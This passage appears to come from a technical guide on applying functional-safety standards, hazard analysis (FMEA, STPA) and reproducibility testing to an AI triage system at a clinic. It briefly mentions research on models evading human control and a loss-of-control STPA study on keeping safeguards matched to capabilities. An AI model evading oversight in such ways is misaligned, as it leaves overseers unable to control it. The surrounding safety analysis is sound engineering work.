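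If the clinic's model alone decides which queue a message joins, level A1 is the closest match. If nurses read every message the same day and the model only suggests an order, level C may fit better, provided the nurses would catch its mistakes in time. A model that wrote billing notes and could not alter the queues would be at level D, where the existing standards are sufficient for all three classes.

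Level D is also the only level at which the table in TR 5469 permits a model to keep learning in service. At the other levels, training must finish during development. TR 5469 explains that a model that keeps learning moves away from its "rigorously tested, ideally deterministic and repeatable behaviour". It is stricter about models that change after testing than about variation between inputs, which a team can describe with statistics.

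### When the new rules will be available

Part 1 of the third edition was still in development when voting on it closed on 13 November 2026. The same is true of Parts 3 and 7. IEC is adding a separate annex of guidance on data-driven systems to Part 3, and has revised the guidance in Part 7 on software proven in use. Publication is expected in early 2027. Until then, a supplier who wants a certificate has to work to the 2010 edition.

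The rule for class II also depends on ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to the proposal for this series, on the website of the British standards body BSI, existing standards do not cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. Part 1 will contain requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and for AI tools that help develop either kind of function, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Teams will use Part 1 together with the functional safety standard for their field.

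Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* will give worked examples. It was a committee draft, an early stage, when its comment period closed in April 2026. IEC could therefore publish its third edition before the whole TS 22440 series is ready, leaving suppliers of class II systems with a rule but incomplete supporting documents.

### Working from TR 5469 in the meantime

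TR 5469 is available now, but it is a technical report and sets no requirements, so a supplier cannot use it to obtain a SIL certificate. A team can still use its methods. The report divides an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, learning from the data, and producing outputs. For each stage, the team selects the required properties, finds methods that could demonstrate them, and sets criteria for accepting the results. The team then has to show that meeting these criteria would make the risk acceptable by an ordinary standard that does not depend on the technology.

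One such standard, known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. The clinic could apply it by having a second nurse check a sample of messages that staff had sorted by hand. If staff had put 1.5% of the urgent ones in the routine queue, a model that misses 1% would do better on that measure. The clinic would still have to check that the model's misses were no more serious than the nurses'.

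TR 5469 also links the test data to the hazards the team has identified, using four criteria. If one of the clinic's hazards is a delayed response to a stroke, the test set must include messages about strokes. It must cover reasonable variations, such as a message from the patient's daughter or one full of spelling mistakes. It must contain enough messages and enough different kinds of message. The model's answers must also stay the same when testers change a message in ways a nurse would consider irrelevant.

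For systems with many possible inputs, TR 5469 suggests treating the AI model as a mathematical model that behaves probabilistically. Testing cannot give a hard upper limit on the error rate, but it can give a statistical confidence interval if the test data are similar enough to the data the system receives in use. TR 5469 describes this approach as a relatively novel extension of assumptions that engineers already make about random hardware failures and software with a long record of use. Braband and Schäbe's proposal to count AI errors towards the limit on random failures is based on the same idea.

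TR 5469 adds that teams should include more rare but severe events in the test, in proportion to their risk. This makes the test more informative but changes the overall error rate it measures. Suppose 40 of the clinic's 2,000 urgent messages a year describe possible strokes, and the model misses 5% of those and 0.9% of the rest. It will miss about 20 messages a year, or 1%. If the clinic tests it on 1,000 urgent messages, 200 of them about possible strokes, it can expect about 17 misses, or 1.7%. To estimate the error rate in use, the clinic would have to weight the two groups' error rates by how often each kind of message occurs in use.

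The report also recommends deciding during development which events would trigger a change to the model and what the team must then do. US rules similarly let makers of medical AI agree on some updates with the regulator in advance.

### Road vehicles, railways and aircraft

Carmakers already have a dedicated document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue sooner than a full standard. According to the proposal on BSI's website, the project drew on TR 5469. The document's abstract says it covers both "insufficient performance", such as a camera system overlooking a pedestrian in fog although every part is working, and "malfunctioning behaviour", such as a damaged memory chip changing the output.

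ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, while ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a fault. ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) includes a section on applying ISO 26262 to AI. A developer who follows ISO/PAS 8800 can treat a wrong output as a safety problem without first finding a defect. They have to derive safety requirements, consider whether the data are good and complete enough, and assemble evidence for an argument that the whole system is safe. Measured error rates can be part of that evidence.

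ISO has also started work on a full standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, registered as a new project on 7 October 2026. It will set general requirements for any kind of AI in production vehicles other than mopeds. Later parts are to add detail for particular methods, such as machine learning. The standard is still at the planning stage, so carmakers can't use it yet.

In Europe, railway suppliers use EN 50716, a 2023 software standard that replaced EN 50128. Like IEC 61508, it ties the choice of development techniques to the SIL, so it mainly requires a documented process. An amendment on AI is in draft. Until it takes effect, a supplier with a learned component has to agree with the assessor on how far the existing requirements apply. A measured error rate alone would not satisfy requirements about how people write and check software.

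Aviation's draft standard, ED-324/ARP6983 from SAE International and EUROCAE, has a narrower scope. It covers only offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers and stop changing it before it enters service. A model trained on 50,000 old messages that nurses had marked urgent or routine would fit this description, but a general-purpose language model probably would not, because most of its training consists of predicting text, without correct answers from nurses. The standard is now due at the end of 2026.

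The draft is easier to apply because it covers only models that are trained on labelled examples and fixed before they enter service. The labels let a team define and count errors, and because the model is fixed, the count still describes the product that goes into service. The draft combines a controlled development process with performance thresholds, while EASA separately accepts failure rates for learned components. Applicants whose models learn in other ways have to wait for later guidance.

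### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a law, so its requirements apply whichever standard a customer chooses. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to set up, document and maintain a risk-management system throughout the product's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must then take measures against them, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and revisit the analysis in light of data from actual use.

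Article 9 also requires testing before release, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. A provider can therefore comply without showing that the system never fails or that every failure has an identified cause. The article requires systems to "perform consistently for their intended purpose", but this is unlikely to mean identical outputs every time, because a probabilistic threshold would have little use if the law allowed no variation or error.

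The Act lets the provider choose the metric and the threshold, so a provider can choose weak ones. Suppose the clinic's supplier promised to handle at least 99% of all messages without a dangerous miss. A program that marked every message routine would meet this target, because only 1% of messages are urgent. If the supplier instead limited only missed urgent messages, a program that marked every message urgent would pass. A useful test needs one limit for misses, as a share of urgent messages, and another for false alarms.

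Harmonised standards are supposed to settle such details. If a provider follows one whose reference the European Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements that the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on risk management, prEN 18228, but following a draft gives no presumption of conformity. The existing international guidance, ISO/IEC 23894, is a poor substitute because it builds on ISO 31000, which takes a wider view of risk as affecting an organisation's objectives, while Article 9 is about harm to people.

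The EU postponed the rules partly because work on the standards was slow. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The listed uses include the triage of emergency patients, which might cover the clinic's system. The system might also count as a medical device, so the supplier would need legal advice on which date applies. Article 9 binds the supplier and not the clinic, unless the clinic develops the system itself.

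### The NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It is voluntary and applies to any organisation and any kind of AI. It divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers responsibilities and policies, "map" covers the context and possible harms, "measure" covers the assessment of risks, and "manage" covers the response to them.

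Under the framework, an organisation can measure risks qualitatively or numerically, and it should document any risks it cannot measure or chooses not to. This is useful for AI because a list of measured risks may otherwise look complete. The clinic might know its miss rate for common complaints but have no data on messages in Polish, in which case it should record that gap.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework does not set an acceptable level of risk, and NIST does not certify organisations that follow it. Two clinics could both follow the framework and accept very different miss rates. The framework helps an organisation decide who should do what, but a supplier's claim to follow it is weak evidence of how often the supplier's product fails.

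### Which to use for the clinic

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, 2010 edition | Current | Software: documented process and correction of identified faults. Hardware: also a failure rate |
| IEC 61508, third edition | Voting closed, publication expected in early 2027 | The same approach, with extra requirements for class II |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published, guidance only | Documented process, with measured rates where proof is impossible |
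| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published | Documented process and a safety argument |
| EN 50716 | Published, AI amendment in draft | Documented process |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due at the end of 2026 | Documented process and performance thresholds |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Law, duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Documented process and tests against thresholds set in advance |
| NIST framework | Published, voluntary | Documented process, with measurement where possible |

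IEC 61508 would be a poor choice for the clinic, even in its third edition. It covers safety functions that control dangers from equipment such as machinery or a chemical plant, whereas the danger at the clinic comes from the patients' illnesses. IEC's draft scope also excludes a single system that can achieve a tolerable risk on its own with less than SIL 1 performance. The clinic's system would fall under that exclusion if the clinic relied on the model alone and could tolerate 20 misses a year. If the clinic insisted on SIL 1, the model would fall far short of the required rate.

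The clinic should build its requirements around Article 9, whether or not the law applies to it. Article 9 requires the two things the clinic most needs from a supplier: an analysis of how patients could come to harm, and a test with limits fixed in advance. It also suits a miss rate near 1%, which the clinic can measure with a realistic number of messages. TR 5469 can supply the criteria for the test data, and the NIST framework can help the clinic with its own responsibilities, such as naming who may switch the system off.

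If the supplier sells the system as a medical device, it will probably have a risk-management file under ISO 14971, the international standard for such devices. Article 9 lets providers combine its requirements with risk management under other EU laws, so the supplier would not need a second file. The clinic could ask to see the file and check whether it covers training data, unfamiliar messages and updates.

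The contract could then say that the system may put no more than 1.5% of urgent messages in the routine queue, with a separate limit for possible strokes, and may mark no more than 3% of routine messages as urgent. The 1.5% would come from the check on the nurses' own sorting. The 3%, almost 6,000 false alarms a year, would be based on how many extra messages the staff could answer the same day. Before the first test, the two sides would agree how many messages to use and who decides which are urgent. The supplier would have to repeat the test on each new version before the clinic used it.

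## Setting the limits of use and finding the hazards

A limit of 1.5% on missed urgent messages means little until the clinic and its supplier agree which messages it covers. If a patient sends only a photograph of a rash, the supplier could say the system wasn't meant to handle it. The clinic therefore has to write down the conditions of use before it looks for hazards.

### The operational design domain

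Makers of self-driving cars call the stated limits of a system's use its operational design domain. ISO 21448, a standard for driver assistance and automated driving, defines this as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function" (ISO, 2022). The conditions can concern place, time or surroundings, or the system itself, such as the car's speed and what its sensors can detect.

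The clinic might limit the system to sorting text-only messages that adult patients, or relatives writing for them, send in English through the web form on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. The system would put each message in the urgent or the routine queue and do nothing else. The clinic would use it only while at least two nurses are on duty and neither the model nor its standing instructions have changed since the last test.

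The team then asks what could go wrong inside these limits and at their edges. Inside them, a patient may describe a stroke as "a funny turn". At the edge, a message may start in English and end in Polish, or arrive at 5.58 p.m. An ordinary program can check the time, the patient's age and whether there is an attachment, but no simple check will show that a message describes an illness missing from the training data.

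In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report from the US Naval Postgraduate School, Kroll and Berzins (2022) distinguish closed worlds from open ones. In a closed world, the possible answers are known from the start, as when a system recognises the staff who may enter a building. In an open world, an input may fit none of the developers' categories, and the system will get it wrong unless it can answer "none of the above". The clinic could add a third output for messages that a nurse must sort by hand, but Kroll and Berzins warn that it is hard to establish how reliably a system recognises inputs that fit none of its categories.

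If only a learned component can detect whether a system is within its limits of use, those limits are no more reliable than the component. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel only on divided highways with clear lane markings. AI-based perception software decides whether the road qualifies. If it wrongly accepts a road, the driver may let go of the wheel when the car still needs steering.

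### Does a general-purpose model have limits?

Khlaaf proposes using operational design domains for AI in general. Without one, she argues, a general model has so many possible applications that evaluating its risk becomes "intractable". Her version has five categories: the field of application, the people involved, how harm could arise (such as through training data or the user interface), protected characteristics such as age or language, and assets such as money and data. Assessors take one intended use at a time and work through combinations of the categories. For example, if they consider health, training data and race together for a program that looks for cancer in photographs of skin, they can see that it might miss cancers in patients with darker skin because the training set contained too few images of such skin.

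Considering health, training data and language together would lead the clinic's team to ask how people with little English describe chest pain. But the lists are long, with Khlaaf naming eight kinds of people and 19 protected characteristics, which already makes 152 pairs. She also leaves the likelihood of each hazard to other research.

A common objection is that a general-purpose model has no natural limits. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes major risks from the most capable models as difficult to anticipate or constrain fully in advance, partly because the models are so general. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts "downstream" safety engineers, who assess a system where people will use it, with "upstream" researchers, who study what a model could do in any setting, such as evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.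 Even the driving standard, ISO 21448, lists the domain of a fully automated car as "unlimited".

Khlaaf answers with the example of aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no standard way to certify vehicles in general. This is a good answer for the clinic, which has chosen one use, but a weaker one for a company that sells a model to the public, because its customers choose the uses.

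Stating a limit also does not make a model keep to it. *OffTopicEval* (2025) measured how well language models assigned a single job accept requests within that job and refuse others. The best model scored about 80% and the worst about 24%. Developers have since replaced many of these models, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones, but a buyer still has to test whether a model stays within its job. The clinic can avoid much of this problem by using an ordinary program to discard any output other than "urgent" or "routine", but it has much less control over what patients write.

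### Failure mode and effects analysis

After writing down the domain, the team could start looking for hazards part by part, using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The table below applies FMEA to the clinic and lists a cause and a remedy for each failure where the team can find them.

| Part | How it could fail | Effect | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web form | Cuts off long messages | The last symptom never reaches the model | Wrong length setting | Correct the setting |
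| Message server | Holds messages overnight | Patients wait | Full disk | Add storage and an alarm |
| Model | Marks "tight across the chest" routine | Wrong output | No defective part | ? |
| Model | Marks "a funny turn" routine | Wrong output | No defective part | ? |
| Model | Marks a message urgent on one run and routine on the next | Wrong output | No defective part | ? |

The rows for the form and the server are useful because each leads to something an engineer can change. The first two rows for the model differ only in the message. The third describes a mistake that appears only on some runs, but it also ends in a wrong output with no part to repair. The team could add thousands more rows, one for every kind of message, with the same result. Splitting the model into smaller parts does not help. A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Any layer could pass on numbers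 that lead to a wrong answer, but training adjusted all the layers together, and none has a separate function that could fail.

Engineers often rank the rows by a risk priority number, the product of scores for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection. On scales from 1 to 10, the team might give the web form 8 × 2 × 3 = 48 and the first model row 8 × 5 × 9 = 360. The model row scores 9 for difficulty of detection because nobody would notice a missed message until a nurse reached it in the routine queue. The clinic can correctly conclude from these scores that the model is the main danger and needs safeguards, but the scores do not help anyone improve the model.

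### Analysing the pipeline instead of the model

*The ML FMEA* avoids this problem by analysing how people make the model. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, most of whom work for the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics, presented the method in June 2025. It adapts process FMEA, which manufacturers use to find weak steps in production, to an eleven-step pipeline that runs from requesting data to analysing feedback from use. For each step, a template lists failure modes, causes and recommended practices. Prompts such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" help the team think of causes.

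The table below applies five of the steps to the clinic. The failure modes and remedies follow the template, while the details are invented.

| Step | What could go wrong | Result at the clinic | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request data | The supplier asks for messages from one winter | Few examples of heatstroke or wasp stings | Specify the seasons to cover |
| Preprocess data | A program deletes very short messages as noise | "Can't breathe" disappears from the training set | Standard rules for cleaning data |
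| Analyse the model | The supplier reports one overall score | Misses among rare complaints stay hidden | Several measures and a study of the errors |
| Deploy the model | Nobody can restore the previous version | A bad update stays in use | A way to roll back |
| Validate the model | The test messages resemble the training messages too closely | The test score is too good | A separately collected test set |

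Every row now has a cause and somebody responsible for it. The method also covers dependence on training data, which older failure analysis leaves out, according to the speaker from Britain's workplace-safety regulator. Randomness in the outputs doesn't affect the method, because it examines steps that people and ordinary programs carry out. After a serious miss, the supplier could use the table to check whether one of the steps had gone wrong. Schmitt and colleagues say that ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI in safety functions, recommends this kind of process analysis for training but gives little guidance on how to do it.

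The link between a step and a wrong output is weak. A supplier could carry out all eleven steps well and still deliver a model that misses 1% of urgent messages, and some lapses in the process may not affect how many it misses. Some of the template's remedies are also weak. Where the prepared data give the model too little to work with, the recommended remedy is to document the transformations, which would help to find the problem but not solve it. Schmitt and colleagues accept that machine-learning specialists already know most of the remedies and that the method's benefits have yet to be demonstrated.

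### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

In both kinds of FMEA, the team examines parts or steps one at a time. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the harm and works back through the whole system, including the people in it. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes its four steps. After the last step, the team can trace each safety requirement to a hazard and a loss.

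**Losses and hazards.** The clinic's main loss is that a patient dies or suffers lasting injury. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) quotes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. Two such states are an urgent message left unread past the end of the day and an urgent queue with more messages than the staff can answer.

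Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "a nurse must read every urgent message on the day it arrives". *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives two kinds of constraint from one hazard, one to prevent it and one to detect it and respond if it happens. In its example, the safeguards around an AI model must always match the model's capabilities, and if those capabilities exceed the safeguards, the operators must notice and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. For the clinic, the second kind would require staff to find any urgent message in the routine queue before they go home.

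The team next draws the control structure, a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back to them. The supplier trains and updates the model. The clinic's manager decides when to install an update, where to set the threshold for "urgent" and how many nurses are on duty. The model assigns messages to queues. The nurses answer patients and can move a message from one queue to the other.

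According to Dobbe, a controller needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the results and a model of the process it controls. Drawing the diagram can reveal that one of these is missing. For example, the clinic's AI model gets no information about what happened to the patients whose messages it sorted. The manager may see monthly totals of urgent messages, but not how many were in the wrong queue.

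**Unsafe control actions.** The team then takes each action in the diagram and looks for four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| Type | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|
| A wrong action | The model marks a message about a stroke as routine |
| A missing action | A nurse notices an urgent message in the routine queue but does not move it |
| An action at the wrong time | The model marks a message urgent just after the last nurse has checked the urgent queue |
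| An action that lasts too long or stops too soon | The manager tightens the threshold during a wave of flu to reduce false alarms, and leaves it that way in spring |

**Causal scenarios.** Finally, the team asks why each unsafe action might happen. A nurse might leave an urgent message in the routine queue over the weekend because the model has been right for months and the nurse has stopped skimming that queue. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* applies STPA to doctors who work with diagnostic software. Its causal factors include this kind of over-reliance, known as automation bias, as well as incomplete feedback and misleading explanations. Feedback at the clinic would be incomplete if the screen showed only "routine", because a message just short of the threshold would look the same as a request for a repeat prescription.

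The last step can also uncover dangers that involve no error. Suppose a patient writes in the morning about a mild rash after starting new tablets, and in the afternoon that "it has moved up a bit". The model sorts each message on its own, as its designers intended, and each is reasonably routine. A nurse who saw them together might recognise a dangerous reaction to the drug. FMEA would probably miss this hazard, because no part fails.

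In STPA, the team looks for actions that would be unsafe in some situation, whatever produced them, so the method does not need a fault. It does not need a probability either, because a hazard counts if it could lead to a loss under the worst conditions. A miss from random sampling therefore appears in the same row as one from a gap in the training data. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) explains that the method is not concerned with likelihood or reliability.

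Because the table leaves out likelihood, it does not show whether the clinic should deal first with missed strokes or with the flu setting. Dobbe defends the approach, arguing that a single probability can cover many dangerous situations that no one has described. That is a good reason to describe the situations before estimating how often they occur, but with only two nurses, the clinic will still need the estimates to decide what to work on first.

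STPA also cannot prove that the list of hazards is complete. The team can check every action in the diagram for all four types of unsafe control action, but the diagram may leave something out, such as a receptionist who tells callers to use the web form. The causal scenarios depend on what the team can imagine. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) identifies two such gaps in existing practice and proposes a version called DeepSTPA. It adds the development process to the control structure and examines the model layer by layer for root causes. Including the development process would let the clinic's team treat a decision about training data as a control action, with the supplier as controller.

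### Harm without malfunction

Carmakers faced the same problem when they began using cameras and software to interpret the road. ISO 26262 deals only with malfunctions because it assumes that the intended function is safe. ISO 21448 covers the hazards that this assumption leaves out.

Such a hazard needs a functional insufficiency and a triggering condition. The insufficiency can be in the specification, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign, or in performance, such as a sensor's limited range. The triggering condition is whatever in the situation brings out the insufficiency. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the motorway. At the clinic, the insufficiency might be that the model gives too much weight to a relaxed tone, and the trigger might be a patient who plays down a serious symptom.

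This resembles a systematic failure, which also happens when a condition triggers something already present in the system. ISO acknowledges that one could interpret these insufficiencies as systematic faults, but treats them separately because they need different measures. The standard therefore applies whether or not the system is deterministic. As with ISO/PAS 8800, engineers can treat an outcome as a safety problem without first finding a defect.

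The search for hazards must also cover foreseeable misuse. A driver might switch on a motorway function in town, or fall asleep while supervising the car. At the clinic, a patient with severe chest pain might fill in the web form instead of calling an ambulance. The clinic cannot dismiss this misuse as outside the domain, because it is easy to foresee.

Abbaspour and colleagues show that the older analysis can miss such hazards. They assessed the hands-off function under both standards and gave the hazard the same severity and controllability ratings each time. Under ISO 26262, the function needed no special safety requirements because the driver remained responsible for the car. Under ISO 21448, those ratings required further assessment of the remaining risk. The case is an illustration by engineers at one company, Qualcomm, who assumed the result of that further assessment.

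ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Requests for repeat prescriptions, which the system sorts correctly in tests | "No rush, but the left side of my face has gone numb", which the system marks routine in tests |
| Unknown | Unusual messages that nobody has tested and the system would sort correctly | Symptoms that nobody has thought to test and the system would miss |

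Developers try to shrink both hazardous areas. They can address known scenarios by changing the system or restricting its use, and they look for unknown ones through simulation, long-term testing and reports from the field. Finding a hazard moves it from unknown to known, which is progress, but the system is no safer until someone acts on it. The clinic can count the hazardous messages it has found, but it cannot work out from that count how many remain.

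When a system's outputs are random, an input can't always be classed as simply hazardous or not hazardous. For example, the system might mark an urgent message correctly on 97 runs out of 100 and miss it on the other three. The clinic has to decide how large a chance of a miss would make the message hazardous. ISO 21448 allows this, because its criteria for acceptable risk can be numerical.

### How well the methods work on AI

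Much of the case for analysing whole systems comes from past accidents. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reject the idea that AI is so new that engineers must reinvent safety for it. AUC, the area under the curve, is a common measure of how well a model separates two classes. They argue that scores like AUC describe a component, and that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified.

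Their closest parallel to the clinic is a model that chose which American patients should receive extra care. Its developers used the cost of patients' past treatment to measure how ill they were. Black patients had spent far less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers were concerned about bias, but did not realise that their choice of measure would introduce it. Asking how cost relates to illness might have exposed the problem, but testing the model's predictions of cost would not have.

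Kroll and colleagues also trace disasters to organisations that rush, hide bad news or blame operators for design problems. Their warning that documentation can become a ritual applies equally to a hazard table that a supplier fills in and nobody reads.

Some of their examples are disputable. They present Chernobyl as an accident without a specific component failure, but the reactor's control rods could briefly raise its power as they went in, and many engineers would call that a design fault. More importantly, past disasters show that systems can fail in these ways, but not that STPA or any other method would have found the danger beforehand.

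Kroll and Berzins examined how AI complicates the US military standard MIL-STD-882E. Analysts who apply the standard must judge how likely each mishap is, which is difficult when the inputs that matter most are rare. For example, a system that watches for submarine periscopes will have many pictures of empty sea to learn from but very few of periscopes. Developers also cannot correct such a system one failure at a time, as they might with ordinary software, because its behaviour is probabilistic.

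One of their cases shows why specialists need to take part in the analysis. Researchers built models to help doctors decide which patients with pneumonia could safely go home. One model, made of readable rules, treated asthma as a sign of low risk, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospitals had a policy of immediately admitting pneumonia patients who had asthma, and the extra care had improved their results. Because the pattern in the data was real, no one could have found the mistake from the model and the data alone. Specialists who knew the medicine and the hospitals' policy could explain it.

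Kroll and Berzins recommend analysing the whole system and giving it ways to detect and survive errors by its AI components. They hypothesise that system safety methods suit this task, and call for research to test this, including on adapted forms of STPA and FMEA.

The evidence since then consists largely of worked examples. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a published safety argument for an advanced AI system and found that it can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. That supports using STPA to check other work, but does not yet show that it reduces accidents. Qi and colleagues wrote that, without a systematic review, nobody could tell how effective or widely applicable the versions of STPA for learned systems were.

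The effort involved is easier to judge. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, which is why engineers mainly use it where lives are at stake. For *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), a study of how companies develop image generators, the lead researcher spent 10 to 12 hours on each of three FMEAs and three STPAs. According to the study, the chosen scope can also change the results drastically. A small clinic could spare that much time, though it would also need its nurses to check the results.

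Language models could do some of the hazard analysis, but they also introduce new hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI tools that help engineers with this analysis. The dangers it found included a tool whose governing rules change between runs and a report issued with unresolved errors. These problems come from the software and procedures around the language model, so a better model would not remove them.

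The clinic should start with STPA, because its nurses and manager can do most of the analysis without seeing inside the model. Ordinary FMEA is still the better tool for the web form and the server. The supplier should provide a pipeline analysis, since only the supplier knows how it chose and cleaned the data. To decide which hazards to deal with first, the team could give each hazard from the STPA a severity category from MIL-STD-882E, and add a probability only where it has the data to estimate one.

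## Reproducing a failure and checking a repair

Suppose a nurse finds the message "tight across the chest since breakfast" in the routine queue. Running the deterministic phrase-matching program once would reproduce the mistake. After someone added the missing phrase, a second run would show whether the repair had worked.

If the clinic's system is a language model, the engineer may enter the message and get the correct answer, "urgent". The model may fail on this message in only one run out of 50, and the engineer has probably seen one of the other 49. A correct answer after a repair is also weak evidence that the repair worked, because the unrepaired model would usually have answered correctly too. To reproduce the failure, the engineer needs to know what could have differed between Monday's run and the later one.

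### Sampling and temperature

A language model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) using probabilities that it calculates from scores. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If *yᵢ* is the score of token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is:

**pᵢ = exp(yᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ / T)**

Suppose the only possible outputs are "urgent" and "routine", and at a temperature of 1 the model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.97. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the chance of "routine" from 3% to about 0.1%, and raising it to 2 increases the chance to about 15%. At a temperature of 0, the program skips random sampling and takes the token with the highest score.

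Temperature 0 makes failures easier to reproduce, but not necessarily rarer. If the model gives the label "routine" a probability of 0.6 for an urgent message, the system will miss that message every time. If the probability is 0.45, the system will classify the message correctly every time, but only by a narrow margin, and a small change to the model could reverse the result.

Many customers can no longer run models at temperature 0. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two commercial services. Eight of the 14 combinations rejected temperature 0, and four accepted the setting but ignored it. According to DeepSeek's documentation, quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), the company's reasoning model also accepts the setting without effect.

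### Rounding and the number of requests

Even at temperature 0, rounding differences can make identical requests produce different texts. Engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, September 2025).

Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, and the results were identical to the last bit. The lab found that the unpredictable order in which a chip's many cores finish their work is not the main reason a language model's texts vary, although it is a common explanation.

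The main cause is variation in the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together to save time. The software splits up long sums differently for small and large batches, which changes the rounding. A server that received the same set of requests would give the same outputs again, but each customer controls only its own requests. The clinic's message may have failed at 9 a.m. on a busy server. When an engineer resends the same text at 9 p.m., the server does slightly different arithmetic.

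Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to a large version of Qwen3, a model that anyone can download and run. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts then diverged further because each token influences the ones after it.

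The lab then changed the software to always add numbers in the same order, regardless of batch size. With this "batch-invariant" software, all 1,000 texts were identical. The experiment used one request and one model, so 80 in 1,000 is not a general rate. Also, not every difference is a failure, since both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct.

Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random draws, does not make outputs reproducible at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical differences shift the token probabilities, mostly those between 0.2 and 0.8. The same random draw can then select a different token.

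### How often the answers change

*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) measured how much models' answers, as well as their wording, varied between repeated runs. Five models answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times each, at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. On some sets, a model's accuracy differed by 5% to 15% between its best and worst runs. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs to 99.6% of the questions in a logic task, but to only half of the college mathematics questions.

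Longer outputs tended to vary more. If the clinic's model writes out reasons before choosing a queue, an early difference in wording can lead to a different label. Atil and colleagues also ran the smallest model on their own computers without the usual speed optimizations, and the variation disappeared. That fits the explanation from Thinking Machines Lab, although the researchers could not inspect the commercial servers.

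Suzuki's newer test, from October 2026, is closer to the clinic's task. Each model had to judge whether documents about a blood glucose meter met a requirement by answering "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine". Suzuki sent all 14 combinations of model and service the same 70 requests, five times on each of two days. Every combination varied in its output, and 12 changed at least one label. Claude Opus 5.5 answered one request with all three labels on the same day.

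Suzuki also ran an open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, on a private server with eight senders at once. With ordinary software, the output varied for 58 of the 70 requests, and the label varied for five. With batch-invariant software, all 350 outputs matched those from requests sent one at a time. Suzuki's employer sells the deterministic system tested in the paper, but this comparison is strong evidence about the cause because it changed only one setting on one server.

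### Unannounced changes

A supplier may also change the model or the software that runs it. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) lists silent model updates as one reason commercial services vary. Faults in the supplier's systems can look like such updates. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, three faults intermittently degraded its Claude models in August and early September 2025. Early complaints were hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback.

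Testing on a single day can miss changes in a model's output. In Suzuki's study, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each request the same label in all five runs on each of the two days. Between the days, the label changed for one request through one service and for two through the other, although the model's name stayed the same. The clinic should therefore ask for a fixed version of the model where the supplier offers one, and record the version with every message. Engineers comparing an old system with a repaired one should run both on the same day, as *Belief-State Engine* did.

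### Agents and their surroundings

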